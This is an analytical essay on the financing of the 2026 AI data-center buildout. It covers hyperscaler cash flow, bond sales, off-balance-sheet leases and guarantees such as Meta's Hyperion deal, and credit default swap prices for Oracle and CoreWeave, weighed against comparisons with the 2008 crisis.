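Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after its results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Amazon's fell 7% in late trading that evening, despite a record operating margin and its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, writes that investors worried about the cash Amazon was burning. Microsoft's shares rose more than 2% in late trading on October 28. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) describes a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders.

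Authers would expect this pattern, but the companies differed in more than cash. Alphabet and Amazon had both missed analysts' revenue forecasts, and Amazon gave a cautious outlook for the holiday season. Microsoft had beaten the forecasts for both revenue and profit. Alphabet's fall in July is better evidence for Authers, because its shares fell even though its revenue had beaten expectations.

### What negative free cash flow proves

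Operating cash is what remains after a company has paid its staff, its electricity bills and, under American accounting rules, most of its interest. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta therefore paid their lenders out of their ordinary business in the third quarter and ran short only because of what they spent on building. A homeowner who could not pay the mortgage in 2008 was in a much worse position, as is a company that has to borrow to pay its interest. A company with negative free cash flow depends on savings or outside money for as long as it keeps building at the same pace, but it is not necessarily insolvent.

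Amazon had an earlier shortfall after rushing to build warehouses during the pandemic. Its free cash flow was minus $11.6 billion in 2022, then rose to $36.8 billion in 2023 after it slowed its building. The present shortfall is several times larger than in 2022, but Amazon's operations also bring in much more cash now.

Companies may also raise money before they need it, so a large bond sale does not by itself show that a company has run out of cash. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, more than four times its shortfall. Microsoft announced a $25 billion bond sale after a quarter of positive free cash flow.

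Whether the companies could stop spending matters more. Microsoft has shown that a small cut is possible. In October it lowered its capex forecast for the financial year from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to ServerNews. About 75% of its capex now goes on chips and other short-lived equipment, up from half of it a year ago. This probably gives it more freedom, because a company can order fewer chips next year more easily than it can abandon a half-finished building. Other companies are increasing their spending. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says it can pay for the plan. Brill and S&P do not expect the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to recover before 2029.

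Signed contracts limit how quickly any of the companies could cut back. Rijo finds $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's quarterly filing, equal to about five and a half years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. The commitments run for many years and include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so only part of the money is future capex. Alphabet might persuade some suppliers to accept a delay, or find another buyer for chips it no longer wanted, but it could not cut its spending to nothing in a single quarter.

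Suppose Larkfield, the small company with $10 million a year of operating cash, has signed contracts to buy $12 million of equipment next year and $8 million the year after, and then decides to order nothing more. If its customers stay, its free cash flow is minus $2 million next year and plus $2 million the year after, so it hardly needs to borrow. If some customers leave and its operating cash drops to $6 million a year, it falls short by $6 million next year and $2 million the year after. It must find that $8 million after it has already stopped expanding, when lenders have good reason to refuse.

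Oracle would find two such years much harder to get through than Alphabet or Microsoft would.

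## How much has been borrowed and promised

In July, Authers reported that the hyperscalers were expected to borrow more than $200 billion in 2026, up from $125 billion in 2025. Those expectations were much too low. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England forecast that the hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. If Authers' figure for 2025 is right, that is an increase of about 140%, rather than the 60% he described.

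The Bank probably counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler, and Authers may not have. But EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the year's bond sales by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $228 billion to $296 billion, so the total passes $200 billion even without SpaceX. This supports Authers' claim that the companies were turning to lenders. It is weaker evidence that they will struggle to repay, since some borrow well before they need the money.

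### Why the borrowing totals differ

Published totals for AI borrowing in 2026 run from about $229 billion to more than $680 billion, mostly because they cover different borrowers.

| Source | Borrowers | Kind of debt | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | Hyperscalers | Bonds, including those in foreign currencies | Part of 2026 | about $229 billion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | AI-related bonds | All of 2026 (forecast) | over $305 billion |
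| Estimate in EconoTimes | Investment-grade companies | AI-related bonds | 2026 | about $368 billion |
| Market estimate in EconoTimes | Any company | AI-related debt, apparently including junk bonds | 2026 | $599 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Any company | Debt for advanced computing, without some private deals | 2026, to October | over $680 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Any company | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | October 2026 | over $1.1 trillion |

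Brill's and the Bank's totals are the best comparisons with Authers' $200 billion because they cover the same kind of company. They probably differ because the Bank's forecast runs to the end of the year and includes SpaceX. The $368 billion estimate adds other borrowers with good credit ratings. It is consistent with the Fed's finding that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion in its total, since $368 billion would be 54% of that. The rest would come from companies with lower credit ratings and from projects that borrow on their own account.

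Oddly, the Fed's count for ten months is higher than the $599 billion estimate for the year. EconoTimes warns that neither total is part of the other. The Fed includes Rule 144A securities, which companies can sell to large institutions without registering them with regulators, but leaves out Section 4(a)(2) placements, in which a company sells debt directly to a few investors. The Fed's figure is therefore too low as a measure of all AI borrowing, and nobody seems to know by how much.

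The $1.1 trillion is what companies still owe, not what they borrowed in one year. If both of the Fed's figures cover the same kinds of debt, companies took on about three fifths of the $1.1 trillion in 2026. They issued $130 billion of such debt in all of 2023. Few of the outstanding loans have been through a recession or even a bad year for AI.

The Fed also found that advanced computing's share of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*. The Bank of England's figure is about 8%, but it covers only the hyperscalers and compares them with investment-grade companies worldwide, apparently including banks. A fund that buys American corporate bonds in proportion to the market now automatically lends a good deal of its new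 money to AI.

With these totals, AI borrowing is no longer obviously too small to compare with the booms that Jordà and colleagues studied. At $200 billion a year, it would reach only a third of the five-year rise in business debt in their study. At $305 billion a year it would reach half, and at the Fed's $680 billion it would exceed it. Debt would rise by less than the amount borrowed, because some new bonds replace old ones.

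### How a company can rent what it might have borrowed to build

A hyperscaler's bond sales don't include what others borrow to build the data centers it rents. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the usual arrangement in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The following example uses invented numbers.

A hyperscaler that wants a $1 billion data center sets up an SPV with an investment fund. The fund puts in $150 million and the hyperscaler $50 million, so the hyperscaler owns a quarter of the SPV and does not control it.

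Next, the hyperscaler signs a lease. It promises to pay the SPV $100 million a year for 15 years, starting when the building opens.

The SPV shows this lease to bond investors and borrows the remaining $800 million from them. At 6% interest, repaying the bonds over 15 years takes about $82 million a year. The rent covers this and leaves $18 million a year for the SPV's owners (ignoring interest during construction). The investors need to believe that the hyperscaler will pay its rent, but not that AI will be profitable.

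If the hyperscaler had sold $800 million of its own bonds, its debt would have gone up by that amount at once. With the SPV, it records no debt during construction, because under American accounting rules a tenant does not put a lease on its balance sheet until it can use the property. It also avoids most of the capital expenditure. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing".

Once the building opens, the hyperscaler must record the value of the rent it has promised. Fifteen payments of $100 million are worth about $971 million today at an interest rate of 6%, so readers of the accounts would then see the obligation. But if the lease lasts only four years, with an option to renew, the hyperscaler might record just $347 million, because companies generally count later years only if they are reasonably certain to renew.

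The short lease is a problem for the bondholders, who would still be owed $650 million after four years and might have no tenant. To solve this, the hyperscaler provides a residual value guarantee, a promise that if it leaves and the building is worth less than a guaranteed sum, it will pay the difference. If the guaranteed sum is $650 million and the building is worth $400 million, the hyperscaler pays $250 million.

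### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta used all of these steps to finance Hyperion, a data-center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 it formed a $27 billion joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that Blue Owl's funds took 80% of the venture and contributed $7 billion in cash, while Meta kept 20%, agreed to manage the project, and handed over the land and the unfinished buildings. The venture then paid Meta $3 billion, at a stage when a company building alone would only have been spending money.

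The venture, nicknamed Beignet, sold bonds to the fund manager PIMCO and other investors. BlackRock, another fund manager, bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025). The bonds had an investment-grade rating of A+, although they yielded 6.58%.

Meta agreed to rent the whole campus for four years, with options to extend. Hyperscalers usually sign leases of at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow, so the bondholders needed other protection. Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions hold, it must make a payment based on the campus's value at the time. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cap on that payment at $28 billion.

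That is slightly more than the venture's original cost, so the guarantee could cover most or all of what the bondholders were owed even if the campus turned out to be nearly worthless, as long as Meta could pay.

Meta says the short lease gives it "long-term strategic flexibility", which is true if other companies still want the campus when Meta no longer does. The campus would then be worth a lot, and Meta could leave at little cost. But if demand for AI collapsed everywhere, nobody else would want the campus, and Meta would have to choose between paying rent on buildings it did not need and paying the guarantee. Meta therefore still bears a large part of the risk of an AI slump, even though it has passed on much of the cost of construction.

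Little of this appears in Meta's accounts. In a filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, Meta says that payments under the guarantee "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded". This is the normal treatment of such a guarantee, and Meta discloses that the guarantee exists. But an investor who looked only at Meta's debt would miss it.

Free cash flow, one of the two indicators Authers recommends, also leaves out most of the project's cost. Construction is due to continue through 2030. If the venture spends its $27 billion evenly over five years, Blue Owl's 80% share comes to about $1.1 billion a quarter. If Meta had also paid that share, its third-quarter shortfall would have been about $3.2 billion instead of $2.1 billion. A company that rents its data centers would therefore look healthier by Authers' measure than one that owns the same data centers,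 even if both had made much the same promises.

Meta's plans for the campus have also grown beyond the original deal. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Hyperion to more than $50 billion, according to *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026).

### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

The Fed's November Financial Stability Report has a section called "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout", which none of the previous five editions had. It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. At the end of June, these companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had also given more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, including take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't use all of it.

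The Fed did not publish a full breakdown. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors used the seven companies' filings to estimate a total of $3.18 trillion, slightly higher than the Fed's chart seems to show. Leases yet to start made up $1.14 trillion, of which Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion. Purchase and supply contracts came to $1.93 trillion, including $707 billion at Alphabet and $279 billion at Nvidia. Guarantees for other companies came to $115 billion, or about 4% of the total. The parts of the estimate agree with the thresholds the Fed gave.

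Most of the $3 trillion consists of promises by the seven companies to rent buildings and buy chips, electricity and other things they expect to use. Very little of it consists of promises to pay if someone else fails.

The guarantees are growing quickly, though. On August 17 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. The deal appears to have come out of the talks Katsenelson cited, though he mentioned a much larger sum, $250 billion. Nvidia must pay if its customer becomes insolvent, or misses payments and does not catch up. The guarantee takes effect in stages as the leases start, and shrinks over 20 years. It nearly doubled Cape Fear Advisors' total, to $220 billion. Nvidia now depends on OpenAI both for revenue and to make the payments Nvidia has guaranteed.

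Purchase commitments are growing too. Alphabet's rose from $707 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September, if the two figures cover the same kinds of contract. That $217 billion increase is more than Authers expected all the hyperscalers to borrow in all of 2026.

Sources disagree about how much recorded debt the seven companies have. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November 16 speech, quoted by Lichtenberg, that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". But EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above $800 billion by the second quarter. Barr's speech is the better evidence, and it suggests that the debt had not passed $800 billion by midyear. Either way, the promises are nearly four times as large as the debt.

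Two other central banks have published totals of about $4 trillion, which look as if they confirm each other but measure different things.

| Source | Companies | Recorded debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Left out | over $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank | The same seven and Anthropic | Left out | over $4 trillion |
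| Bank of England | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX | Included | just over $4 trillion |

Anthropic probably accounts for most of the difference between the first two totals, since it has promised about $900 billion for computing power. The Bank of England's total leaves out Anthropic and the two chipmakers but adds SpaceX and the debt the companies have already issued, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. This total nearly matches the European Central Bank (ECB) figure, but mostly by coincidence.

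### Why $3 trillion of promises is not $3 trillion of debt

The Fed says its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. An undiscounted figure adds up payments due over many years as if they were all due today. In the SPV example, the 15-year lease would enter the Fed's total at $1.5 billion, although the payments are worth $971 million today and the SPV has borrowed only $800 million. The gap between the undiscounted total and the payments' value today is larger for longer contracts.

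A company also gets something in return for most of these payments. When Alphabet borrows $1 billion and spends it, it has to repay the loan from what its business earns. When it agrees to buy $1 billion of electricity over ten years, it receives the electricity as it pays and can use it to serve customers. Similarly, an airline that has agreed to buy fuel isn't in debt for fuel it hasn't yet received. The contract becomes a burden only if the airline has fewer passengers than it expected and can't resell the fuel at the price it agreed to pay.

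Adding up several companies' promises can also count the same spending more than once. Suppose an AI developer promises a cloud company $100 million for computing power. To supply it, the cloud company promises $60 million in rent to a data-center owner and $30 million to a chipmaker, which promises $10 million to its own suppliers. These promises total $200 million, but if the developer pays its $100 million, that money can cover all the others. The ECB's total is especially prone to this problem because it includes Anthropic, some of the cloud companies that serve it, and the chipmakers that supply them.

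The amount guaranteed is a different kind of maximum, because the guarantor pays nothing unless something goes wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Meta will have to pay on the Hyperion guarantee, and that it would then pay half of the $28 billion cap. Its expected loss is 5% of $14 billion, or $700 million. The 5% is invented, but any reasonable guess would give an expected loss far below the cap.

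Barr said he was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The cloud companies' cumulative spending and borrowing had not yet passed those of the telecom companies in the cycle that began in 1995. He was more worried that complicated financing would make it hard for investors to tell who would bear the losses. The Bank of England has a similar worry and calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

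However, expected losses can be misleading when promises come due together. In an AI slump, many tenants would fail at once, while the guarantors were also paying for their own surplus space and chips. Some chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of chips that customers have pledged as collateral, and they would have to pay out just when fewer companies were buying their products. The Fed's $3 trillion is far too high as an estimate of what the seven companies will lose, but it helps show how many of their obligations depend on the same forecast.

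### When the promises become debts

The leases are the part of the $3 trillion that most resembles borrowing, and many will be added to the balance sheets as the data centers open, even if the boom continues. If the $1.14 trillion of rent were due in equal payments over 15 years, it would be worth about $740 billion today at a 6% discount rate, nearly as much as the $800 billion of debt the seven companies have recorded. A cautious lender might therefore treat the companies as owing about twice their recorded debt, rather than the roughly five times that results from adding the full $3 trillion.

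The strongest companies could afford their commitments. Spread over 15 years, Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases would cost about $22 billion a year, or 12% of its latest quarterly operating income, annualized. But part of that income comes from renting out computing power and would fall in a slump.

The ECB is more worried about what would happen if earnings disappointed. It says the full debt from the construction boom would then gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup agreed to take on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it had built to stay off its books. It did so to prevent downgrades and forced sales.

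The comparison is useful, but the timing differs. Citigroup's vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term loans, and when lenders refused to renew those loans, the bank had to act within months. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand their money back just because they are nervous, and Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee until it ended a lease. This gives the companies time to adjust but gives investors less warning, because the accounts could look healthy for several years after demand for a data center had gone. BIS adds that banks provide funding lines to some of the data-center vehicles, and that those that need to refinance could come under pressure sooner.

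## What lenders and default insurance charge

Investors can insure against a company's default by buying credit default swaps, even when they cannot tell how many of its commitments will become debts. In his column on Advisor Perspectives, Authers calls these swaps the crucial indicators to watch, because their price rises when investors worry more about being repaid.

### How a default swap works

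The buyer of a swap pays a quarterly fee. If the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the bonds' face value and what they are then worth, as *Oracle and CoreWeave Credit Default Swap Spreads Widening* (2025) explains. In late July 2026 a five-year swap on Oracle cost 212 basis points a year, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026), so an investor could insure $10 million of Oracle's bonds for $212,000 a year. If Oracle defaulted and the bonds fell to 40 cents on the dollar, the investor would collect $6 million.

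Banks buy swaps to protect their loans, and bond investors buy them to protect their holdings. Speculators who own no bonds can buy them too. They can make money without a default, because a contract bought at 200 basis points becomes more valuable if the price rises to 300.

Most of the AI swap markets are new. IFR's *Taking a position* (2025) reports that hardly anyone traded swaps on Meta until late October 2025, when the company announced a $30 billion bond sale and a market formed within hours. Markets in CoreWeave and Nvidia swaps had formed by mid-November. Swaps on Oracle have traded since at least 2007, so Authers can compare today's prices with those of the financial crisis, and he writes that insuring Oracle's debt costs more now than at any time during it. The increase mostly reflects how much Oracle has changed since 2008, when it was a software company with modest debts.

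### From a price to a probability

A simple approximation turns the price of a swap into a chance of default:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

Suppose a seller insures $10 million of a company's bonds for $209,000 a year and would have to pay $6 million after a default. The seller breaks even on average if the yearly chance of default is 209,000 ÷ 6,000,000, or about 3.5%. At that rate, the chance that the company goes five years without defaulting is 0.965⁵, or about 84%, which leaves about a 16% chance of default.

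Authers gives the same figure for Oracle, reporting that Jitesh Kumar, a credit strategist at the bank Societe Generale, puts its implied default risk at more than 16%. Authers doesn't give the period or the method, and Kumar does not appear to have published the calculation, but the market price leaves little doubt that the period is five years. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, a 16% chance over five years fits the actual price almost exactly. The same chance would imply a price of 960 basis points over one year and only about 105 over ten.

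Traders assume a 60% loss by convention, close to the 64% that WorldCom's bondholders lost. The implied chance of default depends on that assumption. At 212 basis points, a loss of 40% would imply a 24% chance of default within five years, while a loss of 80% would imply 13%.

Implied probabilities also usually exceed actual default rates, because sellers charge a good deal more than their expected loss. Defaults tend to cluster in recessions, when sellers are losing money elsewhere too, and they want to be paid for that risk. If the true chance of default were 1.5% a year, the seller in the example would expect to pay out $90,000 a year and keep the other $119,000 for bearing the risk. Historically, only a few percent of companies with Oracle's credit rating have defaulted within five years. Kumar's 16% is therefore better read as a measure of the price of insurance than as a forecast.

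Prices can also be too low if investors overlook some of a company's obligations, as the insurer Allianz argues in *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt*. Its models estimate how likely the value of a company's assets is to fall below its debts, based partly on how much its share price moves. When Allianz counted off-balance-sheet commitments as debt, the average modeled spread for eight large technology companies rose sixfold from almost nothing, whereas actual swap prices had only a little more than doubled in a year. Allianz also finds that recognizing the leases as debt would move spreads by only about 10 basis points on average, and it still considers defaults remote.

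### Kumar's comparison with other companies

Kumar also told Authers that the hyperscalers' average default risk was only a third of the average for investment-grade companies five years ago and is now about 80% above it. That is a more than fivefold rise relative to that average, though some of it could come from other companies looking safer. Meta had no real swap market five years ago, so Kumar must have left it out of the earlier average or estimated its risk some other way.

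Authers warns that Oracle inflates the average, and a rough calculation shows by how much. An automated news summary from May 2026, *Hyperscalers’ $250B AI Debt Spurs 40% Higher CDS Costs and Analytics Demand*, put the swap price for a broad index of companies at 52 basis points. A price 80% higher would be about 94. If that is the average for five hyperscalers, including Oracle at 212, the other four average about 64, roughly a quarter more than the index. The same summary put the hyperscalers with AA ratings at 73, which is also below the average of 94.

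Allianz's figures differ from Kumar's. The average swap price for its eight companies, including Oracle, was about 50 basis points. If Oracle was at 200, the other seven averaged less than 30, far below the index. Allianz's group includes Apple and Nvidia, which are not building data centers on the same scale, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. So it is unclear whether Kumar's result holds for hyperscalers in general or only because of Oracle.

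Bond yields in early August fit the second reading better. In Advisor Perspectives' *Is There Really Carnage in Hyperscaler Credit?* (2026), the portfolio manager Michael Lebowitz found that since the start of 2025, credit spreads on the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had been roughly flat and no higher than those of other AA-rated companies. Oracle's bonds yielded as much as junk bonds, and he concluded that this was "an Oracle problem".

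### The loop Authers fears

Authers watches swap prices because lenders demand higher interest as default risk rises. In 2008, this led to a "vicious cycle". Larkfield, which borrowed $20 million at 5.5%, can illustrate how. If its chips last three years, it has $3.3 million a year left to cover $1.1 million of interest.

Now its bonds fall due. Lenders have become nervous and want 15%, so its interest rises to $3 million, and it has almost nothing to spare. Its business hasn't changed, but the rise from 5.5% to 15% has put a company that could easily pay its interest in real danger. The next lender will see that and ask for even more.

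The loop can start only when a company has to borrow. Microsoft, which still spends less than it takes in, could wait to borrow until markets are calmer.

Higher interest alone would be manageable for Oracle for a while. Its 2031 bonds yielded 6.23% in early August and 8.47% on December 4. If Oracle borrowed the whole $42 billion that S&P expects it to need this fiscal year, the difference would cost it about $940 million a year, or about 3% of its late-2025 EBITDA.

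A downgrade to junk would probably hurt Oracle more. S&P cut its rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July. 赵 reports in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that about $117 billion of Oracle's bonds are in Bloomberg's index of American investment-grade corporate debt, more than for any other nonfinancial company. If Oracle fell out of the index, funds that track the index would have to sell Oracle's bonds, and the company would have to look for lenders in the much smaller junk market. Moody's rated Oracle one step higher than S&P did, though with a negative outlook. According to 财联社, Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley wrote in July that a fall to junk was not imminent, partly because Oracle could sell more shares.

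CoreWeave is much closer to Larkfield's position. It sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October investors wanted about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June. If it had to refinance all of that at rates 5.3 percentage points higher, it would pay about $1.9 billion more in interest each year. In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026), John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook says investors look unfavorably on speculative borrowing that companies will have to refinance at "punishingly high rates". CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally. He may be right about the business, but the loop can ruin a sound company if lenders stay frightened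 until its debts fall due.

### Prices from August to December

The table gives five-year swap prices, with the chance of default within five years that the approximation implies if lenders would lose 60%.

| | Date in 2026 | Price (basis points) | Implied chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | late July | 212 | 16% |
| Oracle | November 25 | 356 | 26% |
| Oracle | December 4 | 385 | 28% |
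| CoreWeave | mid-October | 1,038 | 61% |
| CoreWeave | November 25 | 1,314 | 71% |

The price of a default swap on Oracle was below 50 basis points in mid-2025 and still about 200 in early August. Most of the later rise came in the autumn. The November figure is from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports that the last jump, of 21 basis points in a day, followed news that OpenAI had missed its revenue goal. OpenAI is one of Oracle's largest customers, so the price of a swap on Oracle partly reflects the risk that OpenAI won't pay its bills.

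The price of default insurance on CoreWeave's debt briefly passed 1,140 in October. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*, cites an S&P Global analyst who regards 1,000 as a general sign of distress. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ*, gives the November price and a default risk of 68%, close to the 71% from the approximation. CoreWeave was already a risky borrower when its swaps began trading. IFR put its five-year default risk at 48% in December 2025, when Oracle's was 10% and Meta's 5%.

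The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record high in October after the company announced plans to spend more on AI, according to KSL's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan*. But the market for this insurance was only about a year old, so its price history doesn't include any of Meta's earlier bad years.

Yields on new debt rose as well. In late October investors were getting as much as 7.2% on investment-grade bonds for data-center projects, according to Bloomberg figures in the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻. Ten-year Treasuries then yielded a little over 5%, so lenders were charging up to about two percentage points extra for the risk. A year earlier, the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus had yielded 6.58%, when ten-year Treasuries yielded only about 4%. This comparison suggests that the higher yield came from Treasuries and that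 the extra charge for risk had not risen, but it is rough because the projects differ in quality and in how long their bonds run. Lenders may also have taken some of their extra compensation in other forms. Brill says they now want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and prefer finished buildings to construction sites.

### Whether hedging moves the price

Suppose a bank has lent Oracle as much as its own rules allow and wants to join another $1 billion loan. It can make room by buying $1 billion of protection against default, and may do so even if it thinks Oracle is safe. If many banks do this at once and few investors want to sell protection, the price might rise from 200 to 230 basis points. The implied chance of default would rise from about 16% to 18%, even though nobody had changed their mind about Oracle.

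Gavan Nolan of S&P Global told IFR he had heard that many banks were hedging their loans to AI companies. Average weekly trading in credit default swaps on seven technology companies rose from under $2 billion in July to over $9 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported by 金融界. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) describes Oracle's swaps as traders' preferred way to hedge or bet against the whole AI boom. The price of those swaps may therefore partly reflect worries about AI in general that have little to do with Oracle.

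Comparing swap prices with bond spreads can help show whether hedging has driven up the price of default insurance. An investor willing to bear Oracle's default risk can either buy its bonds or sell swaps on it. If swaps pay much more than the bonds' credit spread, investors will sell swaps until the gap narrows. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) found in April that Oracle's swap price had ranged from 50 basis points below its bond spread to 18 above. Meta's swap price had been up to 37 basis points below its bond spread and never above it, which is hard to explain if hedging had been driving up the swap price.

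In early August, Oracle's swap price was about 20 basis points above the spread on its 2031 bonds. On December 4, the swap price was 385 basis points, and the bonds' spread was about 350 if Treasuries of similar maturity yielded about 5%. The two had risen by similar amounts, so heavy hedging might account for 20 or 40 basis points of the swap price, but not for most of its increase since the summer.

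But heavy bond issuance can also raise bond spreads. Fund managers limit how much they hold of any one company's debt, and they want a higher yield when the company keeps selling more. Neither bond spreads nor swap prices therefore measure only the fear of default. There is even more reason for caution with CoreWeave's swaps, because contracts on the company covered only $271 million of debt in December 2025, against $14.1 billion for Oracle, and a few large trades can move a market that small.

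### Weak borrowers or all borrowers

Lenders were not also charging more to companies with no connection to AI, so they were not withdrawing in general. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. It had passed 600 in late 2008. Investment-grade yields were high by the standards of the past decade, mainly because Treasury yields were high, and Brill says the high investment-grade yields have kept investors buying.

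Lenders were distinguishing among technology companies too. In July, insurance on Apple was the cheapest among the big technology companies, which Axios attributes to Apple's decision not to spend hundreds of billions on AI. But by October, the selling of CoreWeave's bonds had set off falls elsewhere in the credit market, and insurance on Meta had become much more expensive, although Meta's finances are nothing like CoreWeave's. On December 4, investors sold the bonds of AI-related companies in general, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

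Lenders had charged more first to the weakest borrowers and then to others that depend on the same boom, while still lending cheaply to everyone else. The loop Authers describes was clearly affecting CoreWeave and perhaps beginning to affect Oracle. The calm in the wider market is good evidence that no general credit crisis had started by December, but weaker evidence that none was coming, because investment-grade spreads were also low in early 2007.

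## Who would lose if data centers stay empty, and whether losses would spread

When a home buyer stopped paying in 2008, the lender could take the house. If a data center's owner stops paying, the lender may get some buildings, an electricity connection and aging chips. When Authers substitutes data centers for houses, he is primarily making a claim about what such property would sell for. He also implies something about the lenders, because falling house prices alone did not bring down the banks.

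### A data center as collateral

American house prices fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012, and by more than half in cities such as Las Vegas. But a bank that foreclosed could still sell or rent the house to any of millions of families, and the house would last for decades.

Only a handful of companies could rent a data center campus that uses as much electricity as a city, and they are all in much the same business. The buildings may last as long as a house, and the power connection could be valuable to other industries, since a new one can take years to get. But the chips and other computing equipment, which make up about two thirds of the cost, lose their value within a few years.

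Whether a lender is safe therefore depends on whether the borrower repays faster than the chips lose value. Suppose a campus costs $100 million, including $67 million for chips, and a lender provides $80 million at 6% interest. In the table, the chips lose their value evenly over five years and everything else keeps its value. The borrower repays in equal yearly installments over either five or 15 years.

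| End of year | Value of the campus | Still owed on a 15-year loan | Still owed on a five-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $87 million | $77 million | $66 million |
| 2 | $73 million | $73 million | $51 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $69 million | $35 million |
| 4 | $46 million | $65 million | $18 million |
| 5 | $33 million | $61 million | nothing |

The campus is always worth enough to repay the five-year loan. From the third year it is worth less than the balance of the 15-year loan, and a default at the end of the fifth year would cost that lender $28 million. If the chips instead last only three years, as Keen's estimate allows, a default at the end of the third year would cost the five-year lender about $2 million and the 15-year lender $36 million. These figures understate the risk to both lenders, because the buildings would also lose value in a slump.

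Many lenders have tried to avoid this problem. The $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion campus pays for buildings, power and cooling, while Meta supplies the chips, so the bondholders' collateral should age slowly. But if Meta left and took its chips, the buildings would earn nothing until another tenant installed billions of dollars of its own equipment.

Lenders who accept chips as collateral usually want their money back within a few years, and repayment depends on the price of renting a chip. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and its owner borrows $24,000 at 10% for five years, which takes about $6,300 a year to repay. If customers rent the chip for 80% of the year at $2.50 an hour, it brings in about $17,500 a year. After $5,000 for electricity and upkeep, the owner has about $12,500, twice the loan payment. If the price falls to $1.50, the owner has only about $5,500 after costs, which is too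 little to make the payment.

Google's cloud margin widened, which suggests that rental prices had not fallen much by the autumn of 2026. But newer chips will probably do the same work more cheaply by 2029.

A data center is therefore worse collateral than a house in most respects, so Authers' comparison may be too mild on this point. But collateral matters less to lenders who can rely on the borrower's other business, as Alphabet's lenders can, or on a rich company's promise to pay.

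### From loans to securities

In early 2007 Americans owed about $1.3 trillion on subprime mortgages, or roughly 9% of GDP. That March Ben Bernanke, then Fed chairman, told Congress that the damage seemed likely to be "contained". In October 2026 the Fed counted more than $1.1 trillion of public AI debt, which is almost as much in dollars but only about 3.5% of today's GDP. Private loans would add an unknown amount.

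If borrowers defaulted on a third of the $1.1 trillion and lenders lost 60% of that third, the loss would be $220 billion, or about 0.7% of GDP. Lenders as a whole could survive that. But Bernanke's mistake is a reason to look beyond this estimate, because the amount of subprime lending gave little idea of the scale of the financial products banks had built on those loans.

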